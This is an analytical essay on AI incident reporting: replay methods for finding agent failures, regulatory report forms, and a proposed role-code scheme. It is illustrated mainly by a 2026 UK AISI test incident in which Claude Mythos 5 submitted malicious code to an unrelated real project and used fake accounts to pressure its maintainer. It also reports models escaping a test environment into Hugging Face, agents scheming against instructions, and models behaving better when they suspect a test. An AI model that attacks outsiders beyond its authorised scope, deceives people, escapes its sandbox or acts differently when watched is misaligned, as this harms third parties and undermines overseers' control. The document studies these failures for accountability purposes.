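In a long task, the investigator also has to decide where to start the replay. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied coding agents that took 61 steps on average. They restarted 47 failed runs from many points and counted how often the agent then succeeded. A sharp drop in success after a step suggests that the step caused the failure. In one run, an ordinary search led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and the success rate fell from 9 in 32 restarts before the search to none in 32 after it.

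This took 15,576 continuations, about 331 for each of the 47 failed runs. In 17 of the runs, one step accounted for at least half of the lost chance of success. In the other 30, the chance fell over several steps, so no single step could fairly be called the mistake.

Reading the log takes much less compute than replaying the run, but it was a poor substitute. Shen and colleagues asked four AI judges, including GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success did not drop. The judges picked the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers. This is a harsh standard, because in simulations the replay method found the exact step only 28% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

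Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures by customer service agents. Replay could confirm a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them (11%). Most of the other agents gave up too early. Such a failure has no single action to correct, but an investigator can still replay the task from the beginning with a different prompt or model.

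Tests of log-reading methods can hide these difficulties. In the benchmarks that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes another benchmark where choosing the last step that contains any reasoning finds the planted error 99.7% of the time.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a stricter test that includes a placebo. An AI model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the earlier state, substitute the new action and let the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action.

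In one case, an agent failed because of a missing or incomplete email to a customer. The agent succeeded in 5 of 5 continuations with a corrected email and 1 of 5 with the original, a gain of 80 percentage points. Repeating the original action serves as a placebo, which is needed because doing so at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, successes due to luck would be counted as evidence for the diagnosis.

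The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 points on average over 62 failures, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Canale and Soulis also note that a correction can work even if it is not made at the original cause. Similarly, a steroid can clear a rash that a drug caused.

### When a replay is not the same case

Even a complete log doesn't guarantee an exact replay. Shen and colleagues reran recorded commands in isolated copies of the original software, without internet access, and reproduced only 74% of the runs exactly. The other runs printed values that changed each time.

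Sometimes a part can't be tested because it is unavailable or unidentified. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in service for only a few days, so outsiders can't test it with a different system prompt. In the Matplotlib case, nobody has publicly identified the model. A developer could keep retired models for investigations, but deployers and users usually have no copy.

When an agent uses websites or other outside services, an investigator can replay recorded pages only as long as the agent visits the same ones. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers made a web agent's original first action unavailable and reran it. At the next step, the new run chose the same action as the original in only 28% of cases, and the wording of the pages overlapped by about half. The final outcomes can still be compared, because the different route is part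 of the effect of the change, but the recording soon lacks the pages the agent visits.

Live services can change or disappear, so *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of what leads agents to scheme against their instructions, uses GPT-4o to simulate the tools' responses. This keeps conditions similar across cells, but the simulator becomes another part that could affect the behavior.

A simulated world may also look like a test. If a model behaves better in contexts that look like tests, the replays will understate its real rate of misbehavior. This matters less in an ablation if the suspicion is equally common in every cell. It is a serious problem when comparing models, because one may suspect a test more often than another. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident from its own testing, newer Claude models misbehaved less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

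## What do existing AI incident forms record about the parts?

An investigator can replay a failure only if somebody recorded which parts were running. That record often starts with a form, and the form's designer decides whether a system prompt or a tool gets its own field. Regulators and researchers have produced several forms for AI incidents. Most identify the product or the model and leave the other parts to free text, if they cover them at all.

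### The European Commission's two forms

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents. A separate rule requires the same of developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The European Commission has written a form for each group.

The form for high-risk systems is the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). The Commission released it as a draft on September 26, 2025, and the duty to report was to begin in August 2026, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025). The Digital Omnibus, a revision of the Act, has since delayed some of the Act's requirements, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. *The EU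 AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at least one duty for organizations that use high-risk systems now starts on December 2, 2027. Companies may therefore have little experience with the form so far.

The high-risk form has fields for the product's name, model, catalog number, serial number, lot or batch number, software version and firmware version. It also has a "manufacturer awareness date", so it is probably based on a form for physical products. "Model" therefore seems to mean the product's model, not the AI model inside it. If a recruitment tool runs on another company's language model, the tool's provider could fill in every field without naming that language model.

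Providers describe the causes in free text. One box covers what went wrong, the effects and the "likely causality", and the final report adds the provider's evaluation of the root causes. The form ends with a disclaimer that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system caused or contributed to the incident. Filing a drug report doesn't imply a conclusion about cause either, since a suspicion is enough to file one.

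The two kinds of report differ in whose suspicion they record. A drug's role code follows the view of the primary reporter. The Commission's form has a section on the "initial reporter", but only for contact details, and the analysis section is for the provider. For example, a hospital might complain about its triage software and suspect a recent update, while the provider blames the hospital's staff. If the provider files the report, it can give its own view in several fields, but the hospital's suspicion appears only if the provider chooses to mention it.

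The second form, for general-purpose models, dates from November 4, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes its fields as following the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The law firm network act legal lists nine required items in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The first seven go in the initial report:

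- the start and end dates
- the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- the developer's response
- the developer's recommendations to the authorities

The eighth is a root cause analysis, and the ninth is any related pattern from monitoring, such as near misses. The company can leave both for the final report, which is due within 60 days after it resolves the incident. The initial report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. For a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to start the reporting period.

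The root cause analysis is the most useful item for identifying parts. It must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. "Inputs" could cover the system prompt, the user's request and text that a tool returned, but the list doesn't require the developer to separate them. Ezell and colleagues criticized an earlier draft of the Code because the EU had not explained how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on.

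A bigger limitation is that the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to providers of models, not of AI systems. A model's developer may know very little about a customer's scaffold or tools. Outside reports could supply some of this information. Developers that sign the Code must give downstream companies, users and others a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

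The reporting duty for general-purpose models has already led to at least one disclosure. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

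The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices. The answers would not show whether several incidents involved the same part.

### The forms compared

The table compares the Commission's two forms with a template proposed in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026).

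| | Commission, high-risk systems | Commission, general-purpose models | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft, September 2025 | Published November 2025 | Research proposal |
| Model version | Software version of the product | The model involved | Name and version |
| Fine-tuning | No field | No field | No field |
| System prompt | No field | Possibly, under "inputs" | No field |
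| Scaffold | No field | No field | Possibly, under "deployment configuration" |
| Tools | No field | No field | Free text on links to outside tools |
| User input | No field | Yes, in the root cause analysis | Free text on actual use, and a box for "user behaviour" |
| Safeguards | No field | Failures and circumventions | Free text |
| Role of each part | No | No | No, but a role for each whole system |

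A provider can still describe any of these parts in a free-text box, and a conscientious one would. But an authority with thousands of AI reports would find free text as hard to search as drug analysts find it.

### Frameworks from the OECD and CSET

Sidhu and colleagues also compare two frameworks for what an AI incident report should contain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the first in 2025, a set of 29 criteria intended as a common benchmark for countries and industries. Dixon and Frase at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed the second that same year for a future mandatory reporting system.

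| | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| About the system | How people were using it, its autonomy, whether several systems interacted | System cards, model cards and datasheets |
| About the cause | Direct cause or contributing factor; overreliance, misuse or human error; failures of data, model or system | Structured categories from the first report |

The comparison mentions no separate question in either framework about fine-tuning, the system prompt or the scaffold. CSET's documents would identify the model well, but a model card describes a model as its developer released it, so it would rarely cover a system prompt that a deployer wrote later.

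The OECD's distinction between a direct cause and a contributing factor could separate lamotrigine, the likelier direct cause of the epilepsy patient's rash, from valproic acid, whereas a drug report codes both as 3. The distinction is less helpful when the harm happens through a person acting on the AI's output. If a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse gives it, the nurse's action is the direct cause and the chatbot is only a contributing factor, although the chatbot is what needs fixing. The chatbot would still count as a suspect under ICH's definition, which requires only a contribution.

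The Commission says it wants its approach to align with the OECD's, but its form for high-risk systems has only the open question about likely causality. Sidhu and colleagues warn that such questions may produce uninformative reports if they come with too little guidance and no formal investigation follows.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection run by a nonprofit. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Most of its information comes from news articles, so its entries seldom include logs, system details or the tools an agent used.

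Editors can classify an incident under several taxonomies, though none covers the whole database. The most relevant here is Goals, Methods and Failures, which records what a system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure led to the incident. The editor marks each label as "known" or "potential", depending on how strongly the evidence supports it.

These two words resemble a relatedness assessment more than a role. They express confidence in a cause, as "certain" and "possible" do in the WHO-UMC system. But there are only two grades instead of six, and neither is for a cause that somebody considered and found unlikely. A potential cause also differs from a concomitant, which nobody suspects.

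The causes are often too broad to identify a part. Ezell and colleagues describe a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, which the taxonomy attributes to "distributional bias". Better information might have shown whether the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training had received biased instructions. If they had, that would point to the fine-tuning, which the developer could redo.

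### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

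Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This kind doesn't require injury, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The state could ask for more, but the law doesn't require a list of parts. This is a serious omission for the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, because deception under a system prompt that tells the model to reach a goal at any cost is a different problem from deception under ordinary instructions.

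### A role for each system

The template by Sidhu and colleagues most closely resembles a drug report. Anyone can file it, including a user or a third party. The reporter first describes what the system did, with an instruction to avoid causal explanations, and gives causes in a later section. The reporter marks dates and the numbers of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. An outside body gives each incident an identifier, which links the first report to later ones.

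The reporter then fills in a block for every system "whose behaviour may have contributed to the incident", much as a drug report has a block for each drug. Each block records the system's role as either "main contributing system" or "other contributing system". Suppose an airline's chatbot quotes a fare that doesn't exist, and a traveler's AI assistant relies on it and cancels a valid booking. The reporter might list the chatbot as the main contributing system and the assistant as the other one.

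| Drug role | Closest entry in the template |
|---|---|
| Primary suspect (FDA) | Main contributing system |
| Secondary suspect (FDA) | Other contributing system |
| Concomitant | None |
| Interacting | Free text on interactions with other systems |
| Drug not administered | None, though a missing safeguard could go in free text |

The lack of a concomitant role matters most for later analysis. A reporter who sees no reason to blame a system leaves it out, so nobody can discover that it was present in hundreds of similar incidents. Analysts found the bleeding risk of antidepressants partly because doctors had listed those drugs without suspecting them.

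The role also applies to a whole system, which the template identifies mainly by the name and version of its model. A database built from these reports would therefore tend to count incidents by model, even when another part was at fault. For instance, the scaffold bug that made Claude Code forgetful in 2026 could easily be counted as a fault in the models.

The section on causes partly makes up for this. The reporter must describe the suspected factors, technical or not, and tick any of nine boxes. Three are for problems with the data, the model and the system. Five cover the deployment, the user's behavior, the organization, weak governance or policy, and outside influences. The last is for an unknown cause.

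A reporter who suspects the system prompt can write that in the description. Among the checkboxes, that suspicion might go under either "system issue" or "deployment context", and so might a fault in the scaffold. The form has only one set of boxes for the whole report, so if the report covers both the airline's chatbot and the traveler's assistant, a tick beside "model issue" doesn't show whose model it refers to.

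Ticking two boxes doesn't show that the two parts interacted either. The two invented shops with false refunds would tick the same boxes, even though the new model and the new prompt interacted only at the first. That shop could explain the interaction in free text, but a search of the coded fields would not find it.

Sidhu and colleagues are more specific about parts in their advice on monitoring. They want companies to keep a dated record of model updates, fine-tuning, and changes to safeguards and to the tools a system can use, along with inputs, outputs and settings. A company that did this could fill in a much more detailed form than the one they propose. They present their form as a starting point and may have kept it simple on purpose, since one of their principles is to request only what reporters can reasonably provide in a first report.

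### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues deal with the same problem by dividing the information in two. Some of it should go in every incident report, and the more sensitive or bulky material should stay with the developer or deployer, who would hand it to investigators on request. Arranged by part, their main recommendations are:

| Part | In the report | Kept for investigators |
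|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings such as random seeds | Training details, and secure access to the same version |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing separate | A log of the data, feedback and methods behind each update |
| System prompt | Redacted logs | Complete logs |
| Scaffold | Exact system version | Logs of each component, a record of changes, and the code if the incident is serious enough |
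| Tools | Name, version, what the agent could do with them, and any login or key they require | Every call and response, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after |
| User input | Redacted logs | Complete logs with times and anonymized identifiers |

This is the most complete list of parts in any of these proposals. The entries for tools are especially detailed. For an agent that shops online, the developer would keep a record of what was in the shopping cart before, during and after the agent used it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer information that only users have, as many software companies do after a crash.

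Their list doesn't include a role for each part, because they expect investigators to work out the causes from the evidence. That is reasonable for a serious incident with a full investigation. But most reports in a large database would never be fully investigated, so the reporter's suspicion may be all that anyone records.

Role codes could also help when the evidence is confidential. A deployer may refuse to publish its system prompt, and a user's messages may contain medical details. A report could code the system prompt as interacting without disclosing either, and analysts could still count that code.

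The Code of Practice requires developers to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, according to act legal, but this doesn't help if the logs disappeared before anyone noticed the incident. Ezell and colleagues propose storing complete logs for a default period, extending it if an investigation is needed, and setting a longer period from the start for agents that do risky work, such as helping with financial decisions.

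Ezell and colleagues also compare who could run a reporting system. Public databases can combine incidents from every company but lack evidence about what caused them. Developers have that evidence but keep it private, and they have little incentive to publish some of their findings. A government could require developers to share the evidence and combine it across companies, though Ezell and colleagues worry that regulators may lack the technical expertise to use it.

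### Proposals to borrow from medicine

Several people have proposed reporting systems for AI that resemble those for drugs, at least in outline. In a report on frontier AI policy for California's governor, published in June 2025, a group of experts argued for "adverse event reporting", the term used in medicine. Dixon and Frase at CSET would combine mandatory reports with voluntary ones from the public, as American drug reporting does, and would also include near misses.

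Abraham and colleagues borrow from a different branch of medicine, infectious disease surveillance. They start from the problem, well known to drug analysts, that a rise in reports can mean more danger, more use or more publicity. They propose sorting each type of AI harm into one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control.

Abraham and colleagues tested this on self-driving cars, for which California publishes the miles driven and requires companies to report collisions. The AI Incident Database had 75 such incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and reports arrived 170 days late on average. They found that statistical models alone could not reliably determine the phase, and they recommend that a panel of experts decide with the models' help. Their method could show that a type of harm is spreading, but it isn't designed to identify which part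 of a system is responsible.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) focuses on how to set up the institutions and deliberately leaves out the operational details of reporting, which would include a list of parts and roles.

None of these proposals gives each part of an AI system its own role. Even the simpler question of how a report should capture the contributions of several interacting systems is unanswered, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

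## What would an AI report with role codes look like?

The layout of a drug report is easy to adapt to an AI system. The public record of one incident from July 2026 is detailed enough to fill in most of a sample form. Both the organization that ran the system and the developer of the model replayed the incident and published their findings.

### The incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested how well seven of them could break into simulated computer networks. Each model worked as an agent and had to retrieve protected data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of this challenge. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet.

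In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It also made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. An outside developer examined the code and warned the maintainers, who did not accept it. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

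Unlike drug reports, this incident comes with a count of the cases in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. The runs were not fully independent, though. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. A report on one of those later runs would need a row for what the earlier agent left.

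### The form, filled in

The sample form keeps ICH's four codes but changes code 4 to "not running". The case is the single run in which Mythos 5 attacked the software project. The form lists two behaviors, the attack and the deception of the maintainers, because a cause may explain one better than the other. UK AISI is the primary reporter, and Anthropic adds its own assessment, much as a drug company would.

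"Guess" again marks a role that nobody stated or clearly implied.

| Part | Version | Role | Assigned by | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos 5, build unknown | 1, suspect | UK AISI, Anthropic | Replays, including some with other models | Attacked more consistently than the other models |
| Training | Unknown | 1, suspect | UK AISI, as a hypothesis | Study of the model's reasoning | Unconfirmed |
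| System prompt | Text published | 1, suspect | Guess | None | Unknown |
| Task instructions | Misconfigured version | 1, suspect | UK AISI | Review of the runs | Made the task harder, but don't fully explain the behavior |
| Explicit ban on attacking outsiders | None | 4, not running | UK AISI | Replays with a ban added | 3 of 25 replays still attacked |
| Scaffold | Unknown | 1, suspect | UK AISI | Replays with a corrected summary | Attacks continued |
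| Internet access | Open | 1, suspect | UK AISI | Review of the runs | Let the agent reach real people |
| Cyber safeguards | Off | 4, not running | UK AISI | Anthropic's assessment | The safeguards on a released model would have flagged the behavior |
| Live monitoring of the test | None | 4, not running | UK AISI | Review of the runs | Could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner |

The instructions take up three rows because they could have contributed in three ways. The system prompt in UK AISI's replays includes the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work." That advice is harmless for a puzzle, but it is an obvious suspect when an agent runs out of permitted methods and turns to forbidden ones. UK AISI did not test removing it in these replays.

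The task instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's assessment. Mythos 5 first tried methods within the rules, but these failed. A drug report would list such a mistake as an event, like a medication error, and would also give the instructions a role.

The third row is for a missing instruction. UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people) or to limit their internet use. It had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

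The scaffold is a suspect because its summary of the earlier part of the run used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services. The agent's later work therefore started from a text that described them as part of the test.

Open internet access clearly made the harm possible, but its effect on the agent's choices is less clear. In the replays, the agent had no internet access, but a simulator answered its requests as if it did. The replays therefore can't show what the agent would have done if it had believed it was offline. Telling the agent it was offline might not have prevented the harm. Anthropic's models attacked real systems in earlier tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, even though their instructions said they were offline.

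UK AISI turned the cyber safeguards off to measure what a model attempts when nothing intervenes. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) gives the same reason for a later test. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its released model, Fable 5, would have flagged the attack immediately. That is plausible, but Anthropic is judging its own product, and a flag doesn't necessarily stop an agent.

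The form could also record the action taken afterwards, as a drug report does. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of how the institute designs them. These changes came at the same time, so even if a long period passed without incidents, it would be unclear which of them helped.

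### What the replays showed

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more about its target. They started just before it submitted the malicious code and produced a new summary of the run up to that point. In every replay, they replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person, that the agent was on the live internet and that the project lay outside the authorized targets.

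They ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16. Each replay lasted up to 50 turns and counted as an attack if the agent prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action against the maintainer.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays that had 16 clarifications, so the true rate is very probably above 86%. The clarifications did, however, change its answers to questions. With about four of them in the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack when the task resumed.

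Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary with explicit instructions not to attack the maintainers and to undo what the agent had already done to them. The agent still attacked them in only 3 of 25 replays (12%). So an order worked much better than information, although a developer would normally put an order in the system prompt or the task, not in a summary. Orders in the task don't always work either. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with the mistaken instructions, the agent tried the route those instructions prohibited.

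Anthropic ran its own replays from several points in the same kind of attack, and Bot Mutiny gives the results. The table combines them with UK AISI's:

| Starting point | Change | Replays that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, just before the code submission | 16 clarifications | 100% |
| UK AISI, just before the code submission | 16 clarifications and an explicit ban | 12% |
| Anthropic, early | None | 83% |
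| Anthropic, early | Model's earlier reasoning notes possible harm to real people | 13% |
| Anthropic, middle or late | None | 98% |
| Anthropic, middle or late | Transcript shows that the developers are real | 95% |

Differences in timing and content may explain why Anthropic measured a drop from 83% to 13% while UK AISI found that information made no difference. UK AISI began its replays when the attack was already under way, and from that stage Anthropic also found that information had little effect. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". The drop came from a test that started earlier and changed the model's own reasoning rather than the facts it had received. Deployers can't edit a model's thoughts in advance, so this result belongs in the model's row. It suggests that Mythos 5 would usually have held back if it had considered the harm before starting.

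Replacing the model made a large difference. Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, never continued the attack in UK AISI's replays, and Anthropic found that newer models began it in 0% to 13% of replays. UK AISI also built 100 other simulated scenarios, in which an agent could attack an outside party to complete a cybersecurity challenge:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
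| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Two of these figures need particular care. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might act differently on a real network. Opus 4.8 ran out of context space in 153 of 200 runs, and might have attacked more often if those runs had continued.

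### Where the institute and Anthropic differ

| Question | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Why did newer Claude models attack less? | Either better alignment or more awareness of being tested | Better alignment training may have contributed |
| Did training encourage the behavior? | Perhaps, by favoring models that complete tasks | No single root cause found |
| How much did the mistaken instructions matter? | They don't fully explain the behavior, which also occurred with correct instructions | They made the agent's overreach somewhat less severe |

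On the first question, UK AISI's caution seems right. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated runs, while newer Claude models considered this much more often. The form should therefore record both each replacement model's attack rate and how often it suspected a test.

Anthropic's evidence on training comes from its study of the earlier incidents, one of which also involved Mythos 5. In those cases, the model's reasoning favored whatever conclusion let it continue, such as that its target was simulated. Anthropic found such reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs, but it did not become more common as training went on. In a separate test, more alignment training reduced it. These results count somewhat against UK AISI's hypothesis but don't refute it, because training could reward the habit without making it more frequent in the transcripts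 Anthropic checked. UK AISI says that its own evidence is indirect and that it lacks information about the training.

The third difference shows why the form lists two behaviors. A mistake that blocks the intended route helps explain why an agent would look for another, but it does much less to explain the fake accounts. Anthropic considers the dishonesty worse than in any of its earlier incidents. A reporter could use a matrix like the one in a drug report to rate the instructions as a probable contributor to the overreach but only a possible contributor to the deception.

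### Isn't every output an interaction?

Every output depends on both a model and its input, so someone could code both as interacting in every AI report, which would make the "interacting" code useless.

The best reply is to reserve code 3 for an effect beyond a stated baseline. UK AISI's replays are good enough to try this on Mythos 5 and the missing ban, with Opus 5.5 as the comparison. All four cells include the 16 clarifications:

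| | Explicit ban | No ban |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0% (assumed) | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 12% | 100% |

UK AISI did not report a test of Opus 5.5 with the ban, but forbidding an attack is very unlikely to cause one, so this calculation assumes a rate of 0%. With the ban in place, switching from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5 adds 12 percentage points. Removing the ban from Opus 5.5 adds nothing. If the two effects were additive, Mythos 5 without the ban would have a rate of 12%. Its actual rate was 100%, so the interaction effect is 88 points. With only 25 replays per cell, the true rates for Mythos 5 without and with the ban could be as close as 86% and 31%, which would still leave a gap of 55 points.

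The clarifications fail the same test. Mythos 5 attacked with or without them, and Opus 5.5 never attacked. The interaction effect is about zero, so the missing information should not be coded 3 (interacting). Under this rule, the code does distinguish between combinations.

The result still depends on which model Mythos 5 is compared with. If the other model also attacks when there is no ban and stops when there is one, the comparison would show little or no interaction, and the missing ban would look like a cause by itself. The form therefore has to list the comparison model as well as the baseline.

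Most reporters won't have replays, but they could still use code 3 if they can name the combination and explain why they would have expected less trouble from each part alone. "The model needed a prompt" doesn't qualify, because it is true of every run.

### Which part acted on which?

As in the epilepsy patient's report, code 3 doesn't show which part acted on which or which parts belong together.

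Two more fields would fix most of this. The first would give each interaction a letter, so that all the parts marked A belong to one interaction and all those marked B to another. The second would name the part that each one affected. In Grok's July 2025 incident, for example, the outdated instructions changed how the bot responded to extremist posts, so the second field for the instructions would read "response to earlier posts".

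Sometimes influence runs both ways. Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas" during its run. The scaffold's summary contained the same word, and the model then continued from that summary, so the wording probably passed from the model to the scaffold and back. The form needs entries for "both ways" and "unknown", because reporters will otherwise guess.

### Who gets the blame?

Every report lists a model, and the model's name is usually the only one the public knows. The headlines of both Bot Mutiny and XenoSpectrum name Claude Mythos 5 but omit that the safeguards were off. If reporters code the model as a suspect out of habit, a database will mostly show which models are popular.

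To guard against this, the form could ask what happened with another model in the same setup. In this incident the comparison supports the suspicion, since Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its original runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If no one has compared models, the reporter can still code the model as a suspect, but the entry should read "no comparison" so analysts can count such cases separately.

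Companies have the opposite incentive, which is to blame a user, a deployer or a faulty test. In July 2026, Anthropic described three of its own earlier incidents as closer to operational failures, and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, after replays and a closer study of the model's reasoning, Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased and the behavior misaligned. It attributed its first account to a wish to disclose the incidents quickly. That may well be true, but the first account also suited the company.

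The best protection is the drug-reporting rule that a company can't cancel a reporter's suspicion. Each assessment should be dated, so that a later one doesn't erase an earlier one, and should state which parts the assessor owns or controls. In this case, UK AISI was responsible for the instructions, the scaffold, the internet access and the decision to turn off the safeguards, while Anthropic was responsible for the model and its training.

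UK AISI and Anthropic both accepted some responsibility. UK AISI said its design choices had enabled the behavior to some degree. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic blamed failures in both security controls and model behavior. But this was a prominent incident with two expert organizations watching each other. An ordinary user with only a screenshot is in a much weaker position, and the rule protects that user's suspicion only if the form accepts reports directly from the public.

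### What if the evidence is secret?

UK AISI published the system prompt from its replays, but a business may treat its prompt as a trade secret. Training details are even harder to get. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning but still could not test their hypothesis about training. Anthropic has the training data but has published mainly its conclusions. A developer could code its training as concomitant in every report, and outsiders could not check.

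An access field would record whether the assessor examined the part itself, only the logs, or neither. For the training row, UK AISI's entry would be "neither" and Anthropic's would be "the part itself". An analyst could then give less weight to an assessor who was guessing, while remembering that the better-informed one has a stake in the answer.

Outside reviewers can reduce this problem, depending on the terms they work under. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They work for METR, an independent evaluator, which has a separate agreement to investigate Anthropic's earlier incidents. That agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts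 and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. UK AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of its own incident.

The access field should include any right to veto or redact. Readers would still have to trust whoever saw the secret evidence, but "suspect, according to an outside reviewer who saw the training records" is much stronger than "suspect" alone.

### Does a role imply legal fault?

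According to The Record, the run of incidents at AI companies has raised questions about liability. A lawyer could present code 1 as an admission, so a cautious company might code as few of its own parts as possible.

But a part can contribute without anyone being at fault. UK AISI asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. The most common bad argument, found in 90% of its answers, was that the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant suggested the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the test. The file may have contributed to the attack, but many human developers keep such a file, and this maintainer was the victim. Conversely, a company that deletes its logs may break the law even though the deletion did not help cause the incident.

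The form could state that a role code is not a finding of fault, as the European Commission's form for high-risk systems already does for causation. It should also have no field for negligence. People could still quote the code in court, so a legislature might bar courts from treating it as an admission, while leaving the logs available as evidence. Companies would then have one fewer reason to understate their systems' roles, though they would still worry about publicity.

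### The revised row for the model

With the extra fields, the model's row is long enough to need a table of its own:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and version | Claude Mythos 5, build unknown |
| Reporter's role | 1, suspect |
| Later assessment | Interacting, calculated from UK AISI's replays |
| Group | A, with the missing ban on attacking outsiders |
| Direction | Unknown |
| Comparison | Claude Opus 5.5 |
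| Baseline | 12%, if the separate effects add |
| Observed | 100%, in 25 replays |
| Suspicion of a test | More common in newer Claude models, which may exaggerate the difference |
| UK AISI's access | Transcripts and full reasoning, but not training |

The role is still 1 because UK AISI listed its suspected causes separately and didn't say the model and the missing ban had acted together. The interaction is a later judgment, so it belongs with the assessments.

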